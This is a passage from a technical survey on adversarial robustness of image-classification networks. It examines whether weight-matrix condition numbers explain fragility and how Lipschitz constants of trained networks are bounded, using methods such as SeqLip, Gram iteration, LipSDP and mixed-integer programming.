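The penalty lowered the condition number and improved accuracy under attack, as the hypothesis predicts. But adversarial training improved accuracy far more, while raising the largest condition number about sevenfold. It raised both the condition number and the accuracy under attack in all four combinations of network and dataset, which included Fashion-MNIST and a second, fully connected network. The condition number was therefore a poor guide to which of these networks were fragile, although Singh and colleagues called ill-conditioning only one contributing factor, and adversarial training may have helped for other reasons.

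The last row of the table shows that the attack was weak. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can make every change that a budget of 0.1 allows, so the true accuracy at 0.3 cannot exceed the 96.56% measured at 0.1. The measured accuracy at 0.3 was 97.90%, so the attack missed some adversarial examples. Singh and colleagues also ran an attack with up to nine gradient steps, but only on networks without adversarial training. On those networks, the penalty raised accuracy from 20.47% to 46.35% at ε = 0.1, and from 0.70% to 3.22% at ε = 0.15. This is the study's best evidence for the hypothesis, but Singh and colleagues reported only the ratio of singular values, so the penalty may also have lowered the largest ones.

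They also derived the inequality for an invertible W, which the matrices they measured do not quite fit. The larger fully connected layer has 3,136 inputs and 1,024 outputs, so it sends at least 2,112 perpendicular directions to zero and cannot be inverted. For convolutional layers, they listed the filters as the columns of a matrix and took its condition number, which can differ greatly from that of the convolution. For example, a single filter that averages two neighbouring pixels gives a one-column matrix with condition number 1. But the convolution preserves a uniform image and sends an image of alternating 1s and −1s to zero, so its condition number is infinite.

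Singh and colleagues also moved a handwritten 0 a long way in the direction that a layer stretches least. The picture changed visibly, but the ordinary network still classified it as a 0 with 99.9% confidence. With the penalty, confidence fell to 10.5%. After they clipped the pixels to the valid range, confidence was 91.6% without the penalty and 45.4% with it. The small singular value therefore made the network insensitive to a large change, rather than oversensitive to a small one. This insensitivity matters more in tasks such as image reconstruction, where the output has to preserve detail.

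### From one layer to a whole network

Savostianova and colleagues extended the argument to whole networks in 2023. Suppose one part of a network feeds into another. The relative change at the final output, divided by the relative change at the input, equals the amplification in the first part times the amplification in the second. The worst cases therefore multiply, and for K layers

cond(f) ≤ C × cond(W_K) × … × cond(W₂) × cond(W₁).

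Here cond(f) is the largest relative condition number of the network over all nonzero inputs, and C is the product of the condition numbers of the activation functions.

This bound holds when every factor covers the worst case for its layer. The pseudo-inverse definition that Savostianova and colleagues use can miss the worst case because it leaves out the directions that a matrix sends to zero. They state that the worst relative sensitivity of f(x) = Ax equals cond(A), but this is false for the projection discussed earlier, whose relative sensitivity grows without limit as the part of the input it keeps approaches zero.

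The formula can be repaired for a known input. Split x into the part that lies in the directions W keeps, x_keep, and the part that W erases. If σᵣ is the smallest nonzero singular value, then ‖Wx‖ ≥ σᵣ ‖x_keep‖, and therefore

‖Wδ‖ / ‖Wx‖ ≤ (σ₁/σᵣ) × (‖x‖ / ‖x_keep‖) × ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖.

The pseudo-inverse formula omits the middle factor, so it is valid only when that factor equals 1. This happens when W erases nothing, or when x lies entirely in the kept directions. If x_keep is a tenth as long as x, the correct bound is ten times larger than the formula gives.

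Activation functions cause a similar problem. Savostianova and colleagues assign a condition number of 1 to leaky ReLU, which keeps positive entries and multiplies negative ones by a small slope. This value is correct for a single number but not for a list measured by its L2 length. With slope 0.01, the input (−1, 0) gives (−0.01, 0). Changing the input by one percent, to (−1, 0.01), gives (−0.01, 0.01), which changes the output by 100 percent of its length. The correct constant is therefore 100 per activation layer, and its product over many layers is too large to be useful. For ReLU, where the slope for negative entries is zero, no finite constant exists, and ReLU is not on the paper's list of covered activations.

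A typical image classifier uses ReLU and has layers with fewer outputs than inputs, so the product of condition numbers does not bound its relative sensitivity at every input. The product may still be a useful rule of thumb, but only experiments can show whether it is.

### How conditioning can move the decision boundary

Poor conditioning can bring the decision boundary closer when a layer shrinks the direction that separates the classes. Suppose two classes sit at (0, a) and (0, −a), and a later layer computes a single score with weights (0.1, 1). A positive score means the first class and a negative score the second. If the first layer is the identity, the score is 0.1x₁ + x₂. At (0, a) the score is a and its slope is √(0.1² + 1²), so the distance to the boundary is

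a / √1.01 ≈ 0.995a.

Now replace the first layer with diag(1, 0.01), which has condition number 100. The score becomes 0.1x₁ + 0.01x₂, and the distance is

0.01a / √(0.1² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.0995a.

Both networks classify the two points correctly, and both first layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1. But the boundary is ten times closer in the second network, because its first layer shrinks the useful difference between the classes a hundredfold and leaves the useless first entry unchanged. As a result, the weight of 0.1 on that entry now dominates the score.

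The later layer can compensate for the shrunken direction. With weights (0.1, 100) in place of (0.1, 1), the score is 0.1x₁ + x₂ again and the distance returns to 0.995a. The smaller distance therefore results from both the shrunken direction and a later layer that does not compensate for it.

The same matrix can also make a network more robust. Suppose the classes are at (a, 0) and (−a, 0) and the weights are (1, 1). With the identity, the distance to the boundary is a/√2, or about 0.71a. With diag(1, 0.01), the score is x₁ + 0.01x₂ and the distance is almost a. The layer shrinks a direction that carries no information about the class, so raising the condition number from 1 to 100 increases the distance by 41%. Adversarial training may do something similar when it raises condition numbers, though Singh and colleagues did not examine which directions their networks had learned to shrink.

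*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) finds that robustness in a statistical model also depends on direction, not only on the spread of the spectrum. The data vary much more in some directions than in others, and the true classes depend on the direction of greatest variation. Making the variation more unequal lowered the probability of a successful attack for every classifier tested. But among classifiers equally correlated with the truth, those with their misplaced weight on low-variance directions were more vulnerable than those with it on high-variance directions.

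### Low-rank networks

Much of the later evidence comes from compressed networks. Low-rank training replaces a weight matrix with a product USVᵀ, where U and V have only r columns and S is a small r by r matrix. For example, a 512 by 512 matrix has 262,144 entries, while its rank-64 version has 69,632. Savostianova and colleagues observed that condition numbers rose sharply during low-rank training of a small digit classifier but only moderately in the full network. They argued that singular values grow to compensate for the missing parameters, and that this makes compressed networks fragile.

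Their method, CondLR, keeps U and V orthonormal and limits the singular values of S. After each training step, it calculates their root mean square s and moves any value outside a narrow band around s to the edge of the band. A tolerance τ sets the width of the band so that the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value cannot exceed 1 + τ. They compared CondLR with ordinary training and two methods, Cayley SGD and Projected SGD, that keep full-size layers perfectly conditioned. The table shows results for VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

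| Training | Weights removed | Condition number | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | no limit | 90.87% | 46.40% |
| Cayley SGD | 0% | 1 | 89.65% | 45.08% |
| Projected SGD | 0% | 1 | 85.84% | 41.24% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 50% | 1 | 91.31% | 41.57% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 50% | at most 1.1 | 91.17% | 52.12% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 80% | 1 | 90.54% | 42.37% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 80% | at most 1.1 | 90.63% | 37.60% |

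CondLR with τ = 0.1 and half the weights removed beat the ordinary network by almost six percentage points. At both compression levels and every tolerance, CondLR also beat three low-rank methods that do not limit the singular values. Those methods scored between 28.83% and 38.56%.

The comparison among well-conditioned networks does not support the theory. Cayley SGD, Projected SGD and CondLR with τ = 0 all have condition number 1 (under the pseudo-inverse definition for CondLR), and all did worse than ordinary training at this budget. Loosening CondLR's limit on the condition number from 1 to 1.1 weakened the theoretical bound, but it raised accuracy by more than ten points at 50% compression and lowered it by almost five points at 80%. The MNIST results fit the hypothesis better, since CondLR and Cayley SGD both beat ordinary training at the largest budget. Projected SGD again did much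 worse than ordinary training, with 62.60% accuracy against 93.28%.

All of these figures come from the single-step fast gradient sign method, and the largest CIFAR-10 perturbation was only about 1.5 brightness levels. A stronger attack could change the ranking of the methods. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the condition number from that of the largest singular value. Suppose a layer has singular values 5, 1, 1 and 1. CondLR with τ = 0 changes all four to their root mean square, about 2.65. The condition number falls from 5 to 1, but the layer's Lipschitz constant also falls by almost half.

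Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, used a softer limit, which lets the rank change during training. They added a multiple of

R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖, with α² = ‖S‖²/r,

to the loss, where ‖S‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. R(S) is √r times the standard deviation of the squared singular values, so it is zero when they are all equal. They also proved that

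σ₁/σᵣ ≤ exp(R(S) / (√2 σᵣ²)),

so a small penalty guarantees good conditioning as long as the smallest singular value of S is not too small.

Schotthöfer and colleagues give the example of one layer of a VGG16 network trained on 21 classes of aerial photographs. In the uncompressed network, the layer's singular values ranged from 0.9445 to 1.8627, a ratio of 1.97. In the low-rank network, they ranged from 0.8210 to 2.7785, a ratio of 3.38. Accuracy under a single-step attack fell from 54.96% to 43.39%. The researchers attributed this loss to conditioning, but the largest singular value rose by 49% while the smallest fell by only 13%. On a logarithmic scale, the rise in the largest value accounts for about three quarters of the increase in the ratio. A larger Lipschitz constant would explain the loss of robustness at least as well.

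The penalty helped in all six combinations of data and network. The next table gives accuracy under the single-step attack at ε = 0.3. ViT is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Data and network | Uncompressed | Low-rank | Low-rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial, VGG16 | 54.96% | 43.39% | 53.30% |
| Aerial, VGG11 | 39.45% | 28.92% | 32.85% |
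| Aerial, ViT | 89.71% | 62.45% | 69.94% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 34.97% | 28.74% | 32.77% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 31.76% | 21.59% | 30.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 32.09% | 30.32% | 38.05% |

These figures somewhat favour the penalised networks, because Schotthöfer and colleagues reported the penalty strength that did best under each attack. They also used two five-step attacks, which were not necessarily stronger than the single-step attack. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the penalised network scored 81.26% under one of them, called Mixup, at ε = 0.75. The same penalty strength gave 32.77% under the single-step attack at ε = 0.3. Both attacks limit the largest change to any input entry, so the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does. The Mixup attack must therefore have missed many adversarial examples, so its high score is weak evidence of robustness.

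Schotthöfer and colleagues also tested the penalty without compression, applying it to a full-size VGG16 on the aerial photographs. Accuracy at ε = 0.3 was 54.96% with no penalty. It fell to 48.89% at strength 0.01 and rose to 68.01% at strength 0.1, a large gain that compression cannot explain. But R(S) depends on the size of the singular values as well as on conditioning, because halving every singular value divides R by four. For the singular values 3 and 1, R is about 5.66; for 1.5 and 0.5, it is about 1.41, although the ratio is still 3. The penalty therefore encourages smaller weights as well as more equal singular values.

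### Pruned networks

Pruning compresses a network by setting individual weights to zero. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, tried to explain why moderate pruning can improve robustness but extreme pruning harms it. In their account, removing weights first reduces the Lipschitz constant. Beyond some point, rows or columns of the weight matrix become almost entirely zero, the condition number rises sharply, and its effect on robustness outweighs that of the smaller Lipschitz constant.

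Their central theorem states that

L / (2‖W‖) ≤ cond(W),

where L is the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores and ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. Feng and colleagues read this as showing that the condition number must rise when pruning makes ‖W‖ small. The inequality cannot support that reading. Their proof treats the network as a linear map y = Wx, for which the difference between two scores changes by at most 2‖W‖ per unit of input. L is therefore at most 2‖W‖, and the left side never exceeds 1. The condition number is never below 1, so the inequality holds for every matrix and puts no new restriction on either quantity.

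Their training penalty does not target the condition number directly either. For each layer it adds

log(0.0001 + ‖W‖_F²)

to the loss, where ‖W‖_F² is the sum of the squared weights, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. The matrices diag(1, 0.01) and diag(0.707, 0.707) have almost the same penalty, although their condition numbers are 100 and 1. Gradient descent on this penalty alone shrinks every singular value by the same proportion, so the ratio stays exactly the same. Feng and colleagues argue that the penalty limits the largest singular value and so keeps the condition number from growing too large, but a limit on the numerator does not limit the ratio. They did find lower condition numbers in networks trained with their method. This must have come from the interaction between the penalty and the rest of training.

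The experiments are stronger than those on low-rank networks. Feng and colleagues used adversarial training and tested against several attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks designed to avoid overestimating robustness. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, they compared the same pruning method with and without the penalty, using a wide 28-layer network. The penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.92% to 54.09% with 90% of the weights removed, and from 45.61% to 53.54% with 95% removed. Penalising weight size therefore helped these pruned networks, and helped more when pruning was heavier, but the results don't show that better conditioning was the reason.

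### Size and spread of the singular values

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, separated the overall size of a matrix from the way its singular values share that size. Suppose W has n singular values, the k largest make up a share 1 − e of their sum, and the smallest of those k is (1 − b)σ₁. Then k(1 − b)σ₁ is at most (1 − e) times the sum. The sum itself is at most √n ‖W‖_F, which gives

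σ₁ ≤ ((1 − e)/(1 − b)) × (√n/k) × ‖W‖_F.

With ‖W‖_F fixed, the bound on the largest singular value rises as fewer directions dominate. The bound can be loose, because σ₁ can never exceed ‖W‖_F, but an exact example shows the effect. If 100 singular values all equal 1, their squares sum to 100. If only four are nonzero and equal, each must be 5 to give the same sum, which makes the matrix's Lipschitz constant five times larger.

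The pseudo-inverse condition number is 1 in both cases, so it does not reflect this change. The ordinary condition number goes from 1 to infinity, which does not reflect the factor of five either. Barsbey and colleagues found that attacks exploited the strongly amplified directions in networks with various architectures, and that the weakness persisted under adversarial training. Their account explains why compression, a high condition number and fragility often occur together. The directions with the largest singular values cause the fragility, and the condition number rises as a side effect.

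Low rank may also make networks fragile by causing features, the patterns a network represents internally, to overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial vulnerability to this overlap. A network with more features than dimensions has to store some of them in overlapping directions, so an attack on one feature also disturbs others. The paper reports experiments on vision transformers trained with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower the effective rank, and concludes that weight decay can make this vulnerability worse. But Feng and colleagues found that penalising weight size helped, so the effect seems to depend on how the penalty changes the rest of the network.

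Ludwig (2025), in *The Condition Number as a Scale-Invariant Proxy for Information Encoding*, suggests that a high condition number may be a sign of successful learning, because a well-trained layer may amplify useful directions and compress irrelevant ones. For a linear layer with Gaussian inputs and singular values σᵢ, the entropy of the output, a measure of its unpredictability, equals a constant plus the sum of log₂σᵢ. If the sum of the squared singular values is fixed, the entropy is largest when they are all equal, so an ill-conditioned layer discards more of the variation in its input. Ludwig tested language models that forget old skills when they learn new ones, and did not test adversarial attacks. But his interpretation fits the results of Singh and colleagues, who found that among the networks without the penalty, the most robust had the highest condition numbers.

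To isolate the effect of the condition number, an experiment would have to change the smallest singular values while keeping the largest singular values and the margins fixed. None of the studies on training penalties did this. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly linked vulnerability to large singular values and paid little attention to the directions of the smallest. It adds that near-zero singular values suppress the gradients that attacks follow, and that restoring these gradients makes attacks stronger. Poor conditioning can therefore hide adversarial examples from weak gradient attacks, which makes these attacks particularly unsuitable for testing whether poor conditioning makes networks fragile.

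### Sensitivity at individual images

Measuring the condition number of the whole network at one image avoids some problems of the layerwise approach. In *Adversarial Ink*, Beerens and Higham (2023) calculated this number, ‖x‖ ‖J(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖, for 1,000 correctly classified MNIST digits, using a network with one hidden layer. They also searched for the smallest relative change to each image that altered its prediction. Images with higher condition numbers tended to need smaller changes (correlation −0.52), but the condition number accounted for only about 27% of the variation.

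Beerens and Higham also designed attacks that change each pixel in proportion to its brightness, which alters the digit but not the black background. With a condition number adapted to such changes, the correlations were −0.33 and −0.34 for two versions of the attack. They suggested that these attacks require larger changes, for which the slope at the original image is a less accurate guide.

Another likely reason for the weak correlations is that the formula uses the length of the score vector instead of the margin. The scores (10, 9.9) and (10, −10) have almost the same length, but their margins are 0.1 and 20. Two images with these scores, the same length and the same Jacobian would have almost the same condition number, although one is 200 times closer to a tie according to the linear approximation.

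A related line of work measures the change in the predicted probabilities. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) uses the Fisher information matrix of the input,

G(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ is the probability of class i and gᵢ is the gradient of log pᵢ with respect to the pixels. For a small change δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is about ½ δᵀGδ. For a fixed length of δ, it is largest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue λ₁, where it equals ½ λ₁‖δ‖².

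The square root of λ₁ is therefore a local Lipschitz constant for the predicted probabilities, with distance measured in a way suited to distributions. With 10 classes, G has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, so for a 784-pixel image the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest is always infinite and therefore useless here. This approach supports the importance of the largest stretch but not of the condition number.

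Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, tried to turn the idea into a defence. Calculating λ₁ took too much computation, so they replaced G with the corresponding matrix for the output probabilities and penalised the sum of its eigenvalues, Σᵢ 1/pᵢ. They reported fewer successful attacks on several networks, with clean accuracy largely unchanged. But the substitution drops the Jacobian, which describes how sensitive the network is to changes in its input pixels, so the new penalty depends only on the network's confidence and is smallest when all classes are equally likely.

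In a two-class example, the penalty can even increase the largest eigenvalue of G, which it is meant to reduce. Let the probability of the first class, p, be the sigmoid of a score w·x. The largest eigenvalue is then p(1 − p)‖w‖². As p rises from 0.5 to 0.999, the eigenvalue falls from 0.25‖w‖² to about 0.001‖w‖² for a fixed ‖w‖, while the penalty rises from 4 to about 1,001. Lowering the confidence therefore reduces the penalty but raises the eigenvalue, unless ‖w‖ shrinks enough to compensate. The defence may work for other reasons, and Shen and colleagues compare it to label smoothing, which trains networks to be less confident.

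A small eigenvalue at a confident prediction does not guarantee safety either, because it can reflect the flat part of the sigmoid that stalled the early attacks of Biggio and colleagues. Researchers still use the eigenvalue to guide training. For example, *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) estimates the largest eigenvalue of the same input-space matrix from the gradients of the class probabilities.

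## 2018 to 2026: Computing the Lipschitz constant of a trained network

A Lipschitz certificate needs an upper bound on the network's constant, and a tighter bound certifies a larger radius. The tightest bound is the exact constant, but Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing it is NP-hard, even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore compute it exactly for all such networks unless P = NP.

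Their proof uses a network that adds up its hidden units:

f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(wₙ·x).

A unit that is on contributes its weight vector w_k to the gradient, and a unit that is off contributes nothing. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, every combination of on and off occurs for some input. The Lipschitz constant is then the length of the longest sum that any subset of the vectors can produce. With s_k = 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off, the squared length of the sum is

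sᵀHs, where entry (j, k) of H is w_j·w_k.

Maximising this kind of function over all s is NP-hard, and a fast method for computing Lipschitz constants would also solve this problem. It is hard because adding a vector can lengthen or shorten the sum, depending on which others are already in it. A layer of 100 units has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, too many to check one by one.

Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) concluded in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* that no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate even the local constant with a nontrivial guarantee. Both hardness results concern the worst case, so it is still possible to compute exact answers for small networks and useful upper bounds for many larger ones.

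### SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux also proposed SeqLip, which tightens the product bound by calculating how closely the activations can align one layer's most stretched direction with the next layer's. For a three-layer network with Jacobian W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, it lets each diagonal entry of D₁ and D₂ take any value from 0 to 1, even if no input produces that combination. This can only raise the Jacobian's maximum norm, so the result is still an upper bound.

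Searching over D₁ and D₂ together would take too long, so SeqLip separates them. It writes each weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and the columns of V and U are the corresponding input and output directions. Splitting Σ₂ into two square roots gives

L ≤ max over D₂ of ‖Σ₃V₃ᵀD₂U₂Σ₂^½‖ × max over D₁ of ‖Σ₂^½V₂ᵀD₁U₁Σ₁‖.

In the best case, each layer has one dominant singular value and its directions are random. Scaman and Virmaux showed that each activation layer then reduces the bound by a factor of about π. A network with five linear layers has four activation layers, so its bound falls by a factor of π⁴, or about 97.

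Trained networks gain less. The next table shows results for networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. With so few inputs, a grid search closely approximates the true Lipschitz constant.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 21.47 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.87 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

At ten layers, SeqLip is almost eight times tighter than the product bound but still 144 times the steepest slope found. For a trained AlexNet, SeqLip lowered the bound from 36.2 million to 5.45 million. The lower figure isn't a guaranteed upper bound, because Scaman and Virmaux kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer and searched for the best D by gradient ascent, which gives too small a result if it misses the maximum.

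### Spectral norms from below and from above

The product bound requires the spectral norm of every layer. The classical way to compute it is power iteration, which starts with a random unit vector v, multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ, rescales it to length one, and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of v along the i-th singular direction by σᵢ² before rescaling, so the most stretched direction gradually dominates. The estimate is ‖Wv‖, which approaches the spectral norm σ₁ from below because W cannot stretch a unit vector to a length greater than σ₁.

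Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, approached it from above. Gram iteration replaces a matrix G with GᵀG, which squares every singular value, and repeats this several times. It then takes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and undoes the squaring by taking a root. After t rounds this gives

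σ₁ ≤ (σ₁ᵐ + σ₂ᵐ + … + σₙᵐ)^(1/m), with m = 2^(t+1).

The right side is always at least σ₁, and the largest term dominates as m grows. The two methods give the following values for diag(2, 1), whose spectral norm is 2, when power iteration starts from a vector with equal entries.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |
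| 3 | 1.9998 | 2.000002 |

Power iteration slows down when the two largest singular values are close. On random matrices with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns, Delattre and colleagues needed up to 5,000 rounds of power iteration to converge fully, compared with fewer than 15 rounds of Gram iteration. Even if all 1,000 singular values were equal, nine Gram rounds would bring the bound within 0.7% of the true value. Each Gram round takes more computation because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. This is manageable for convolutions because the Fourier transform splits the layer into many small matrices.

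*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) extends the convergence proof to any matrix norm. Repeated squaring would soon produce numbers too large for a computer to store, so the algorithm rescales the matrix in each round. The paper stresses that the algorithm must undo this rescaling exactly at the end, or the result may no longer be an upper bound.

If the computed value of L is too small, the certified radius is too large and the guarantee can be false. Delattre and colleagues found an underestimate of one layer's norm in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. A formula by Singla and colleagues gives an upper bound on a convolution's norm, but their method evaluates the formula by power iteration, which can return a value below that bound. For this layer it returned 2.03, while the reference value was 2.05.

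Small errors also multiply across layers. When Delattre and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with a penalty on spectral norms above 1, the version that used power iteration left a norm of 1.1. If 20 layers each had a norm of 1.1 but were estimated at 1, the true product would be 6.7 times the estimate, and a certificate based on the estimate would claim a radius 6.7 times too large. Gram iteration kept the norms at the target. It also bounded a 152-layer network in 0.26 seconds, while a method that computes all the singular values took 725 seconds to give essentially the same bound.

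### LipSDP

The product bound is loose because it multiplies the layers' spectral norms, so computing each norm accurately doesn't make it tight. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) instead bounded several layers at once. Their method, LipSDP, uses semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation in which a matrix M built from the unknowns must satisfy vᵀMv ≤ 0 for every vector v.

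The method first describes each activation by its range of slopes. Suppose that the slope between any two points on the activation's graph lies between α and β. If the input to a unit changes by Δ, its output changes by some d between αΔ and βΔ, which is equivalent to the quadratic constraint

(d − αΔ)(βΔ − d) ≥ 0.

For ReLU, α = 0 and β = 1, so the constraint is d(Δ − d) ≥ 0. Fazlyab and colleagues use the same range for the sigmoid. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so a narrower range would also be valid and could tighten the bound.

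A small network shows how the constraints produce a bound. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 2).

This function rises from 0 to 2 between x = 0 and x = 2 and is flat elsewhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two weight matrices both have spectral norm √2, which gives a product bound of 2. Suppose the input changes by Δ and the two units change by d₁ and d₂. The output then changes by d₁ − d₂, and the goal is to find the smallest q for which (d₁ − d₂)² ≤ qΔ². LipSDP looks for multipliers t₁ and t₂, both zero or more, such that

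(d₁ − d₂)² − qΔ² + 2t₁d₁(Δ − d₁) + 2t₂d₂(Δ − d₂) ≤ 0

for all real numbers Δ, d₁ and d₂. In the actual network, the last two terms are never negative, so the first two must add up to zero or less. With q = t₁ = t₂ = 1, the left side simplifies to −(Δ − d₁ − d₂)², which is never positive. This proves that L ≤ 1, which is exact.

For any ReLU network with one hidden layer, the same condition is that the matrix

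M = [[−qI, W₁ᵀT], [TW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T]]

satisfies vᵀMv ≤ 0 for every v, where T is a diagonal matrix that holds the multipliers. The solver minimises q over all allowed q and T, and the Lipschitz bound is √q. Since M depends linearly on q and T, the problem is convex and the solver can't get stuck in a local minimum. A deeper network adds a block to M for each layer.

LipSDP-Neuron uses a separate multiplier for each hidden unit. LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, which is faster but gives looser bounds. A third version, LipSDP-Network, adds constraints on pairs of units and should be the tightest, but its extra constraints are false. They assume that any two ReLUs satisfy

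(Δ₁ − Δ₂)(d₁ − d₂) ≥ (d₁ − d₂)².

If one ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1 and the other's rises from −2 to −1, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. For the small network above, this constraint with a suitable multiplier cancels (d₁ − d₂)². Any q above zero then satisfies LipSDP-Network, which would mean that f is constant. Only the Neuron and Layer versions give valid bounds.

The cost rises steeply with width. Fazlyab and colleagues report these times for networks with one hidden layer:

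| Hidden units | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 s | 3 s |
| 1,000 | 28 s | 18 s |
| 2,000 | 201 s | 146 s |
| 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |

Doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 units makes LipSDP-Neuron about seven times slower. For deep networks, the researchers bounded groups of five layers separately and multiplied the results, so the time grew roughly in proportion to depth, reaching 708 seconds for LipSDP-Neuron on 500 layers of 100 units. But multiplying the groups' bounds brings back some of the looseness of the product bound. Convolutional networks are even harder to bound, because LipSDP treats every output of a convolution as a separate unit. A layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 values has 65,536 units, over 20 times as many as the widest network in the table.

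On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip. They concluded that the bounds were nearly exact, because they were close to the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they took as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. In a ReLU network, however, this norm can exceed the true constant. Consider

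f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1).

The slope is 1 when x is above 1 or below −1, and 0 in between, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. The product of the weight matrices is 2 because it counts both units as on at once, which no input can cause. SeqLip and LipSDP also give 2 because neither uses the biases, which keep the units from being on together. Agreement among these three bounds is therefore weak evidence that a bound is exact.

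### Polynomial optimisation

LipSDP measures input changes in the L2 norm. Converting its bound to the L-infinity norm multiplies the bound by the square root of the number of inputs, which is a factor of 28 for a 784-pixel MNIST digit. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) avoids this conversion by bounding the L-infinity constant directly.

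Their method, LiPopt, treats the slope of each activation as a variable s between 0 and 1. The slope of the whole network is then a polynomial in these variables. In the first small example it is s₁ − s₂, and the identity

1 − (s₁ − s₂) = (1 − s₁) + s₂

proves that it can't exceed 1, since both terms on the right are zero or more. For larger networks, LiPopt looks for the smallest λ for which λ minus the polynomial is a sum of products of the factors s and 1 − s, with weights of zero or more. If the degree of these products is limited, this is a linear program. Every solution gives a valid upper bound, and raising the limit can tighten it.

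The linear programs grow quickly with the degree. For an MNIST network with 100 hidden units, the basic version has about 1.5 million unknowns at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3. Latorre and colleagues reduced these numbers by leaving out products of variables that the network doesn't connect. This helps most in convolutional and pruned networks.

Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, also took the biases into account. For a ReLU with input z, they required its slope u to satisfy

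u(u − 1) = 0 and (u − ½)z ≥ 0.

The first condition makes u either 0 or 1, and the second makes it 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. In the second small example, these conditions rule out having both units on, which gives the correct maximum slope of 1. Solving the problem exactly is still too hard for large networks, so Chen and colleagues replaced it with semidefinite programs that give upper bounds.

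The next table compares methods on a fully connected random network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden units, and on a trained MNIST network with 500 hidden units. All values are for one class score, with input changes measured in the L-infinity norm. "Second-order" is the main method of Chen and colleagues, and Shor's relaxation is a simpler semidefinite program.

| Method | Random network | Time | MNIST network | Time |
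|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiPopt, degree 3 | 4.68 | 71 s | out of memory | – |
| Shor's relaxation | – | – | 17.85 | 2,869 s |
| Second-order | 2.68 | 10 s | 14.56 | 12,246 s |
| Steepest of 50,000 sampled slopes | 1.86 | – | 9.69 | – |

The bounds are much closer to the sampled slopes than the bounds for the deep networks in the SeqLip table, but these networks have only one hidden layer, and the tightest MNIST bound took 3.4 hours to compute. A local bound around one input took 5.7 hours and lowered the value only from 14.56 to 12.70. Computing a local bound for each of the 10,000 test images would have taken too long, so Chen and colleagues computed one bound for each pair of classes over a region that contains every possible digit image. With these bounds, they certified 67.63% of the test images against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

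### Exact and local methods

Jordan and Dimakis computed the local constant exactly by mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. If a ReLU's input z lies between l < 0 and h > 0, a variable a that must be 0 or 1 can describe its output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ha, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

When a = 1, these conditions force y = z, and when a = 0, they force y = 0. Similar conditions describe how the gradient passes back through the same ReLU. For a single score and the L1 or L-infinity norm, the solver can then maximise the size of the gradient over all inputs in the region. The solving time grows exponentially in the worst case, but Jordan and Dimakis note that solvers are usually much faster.

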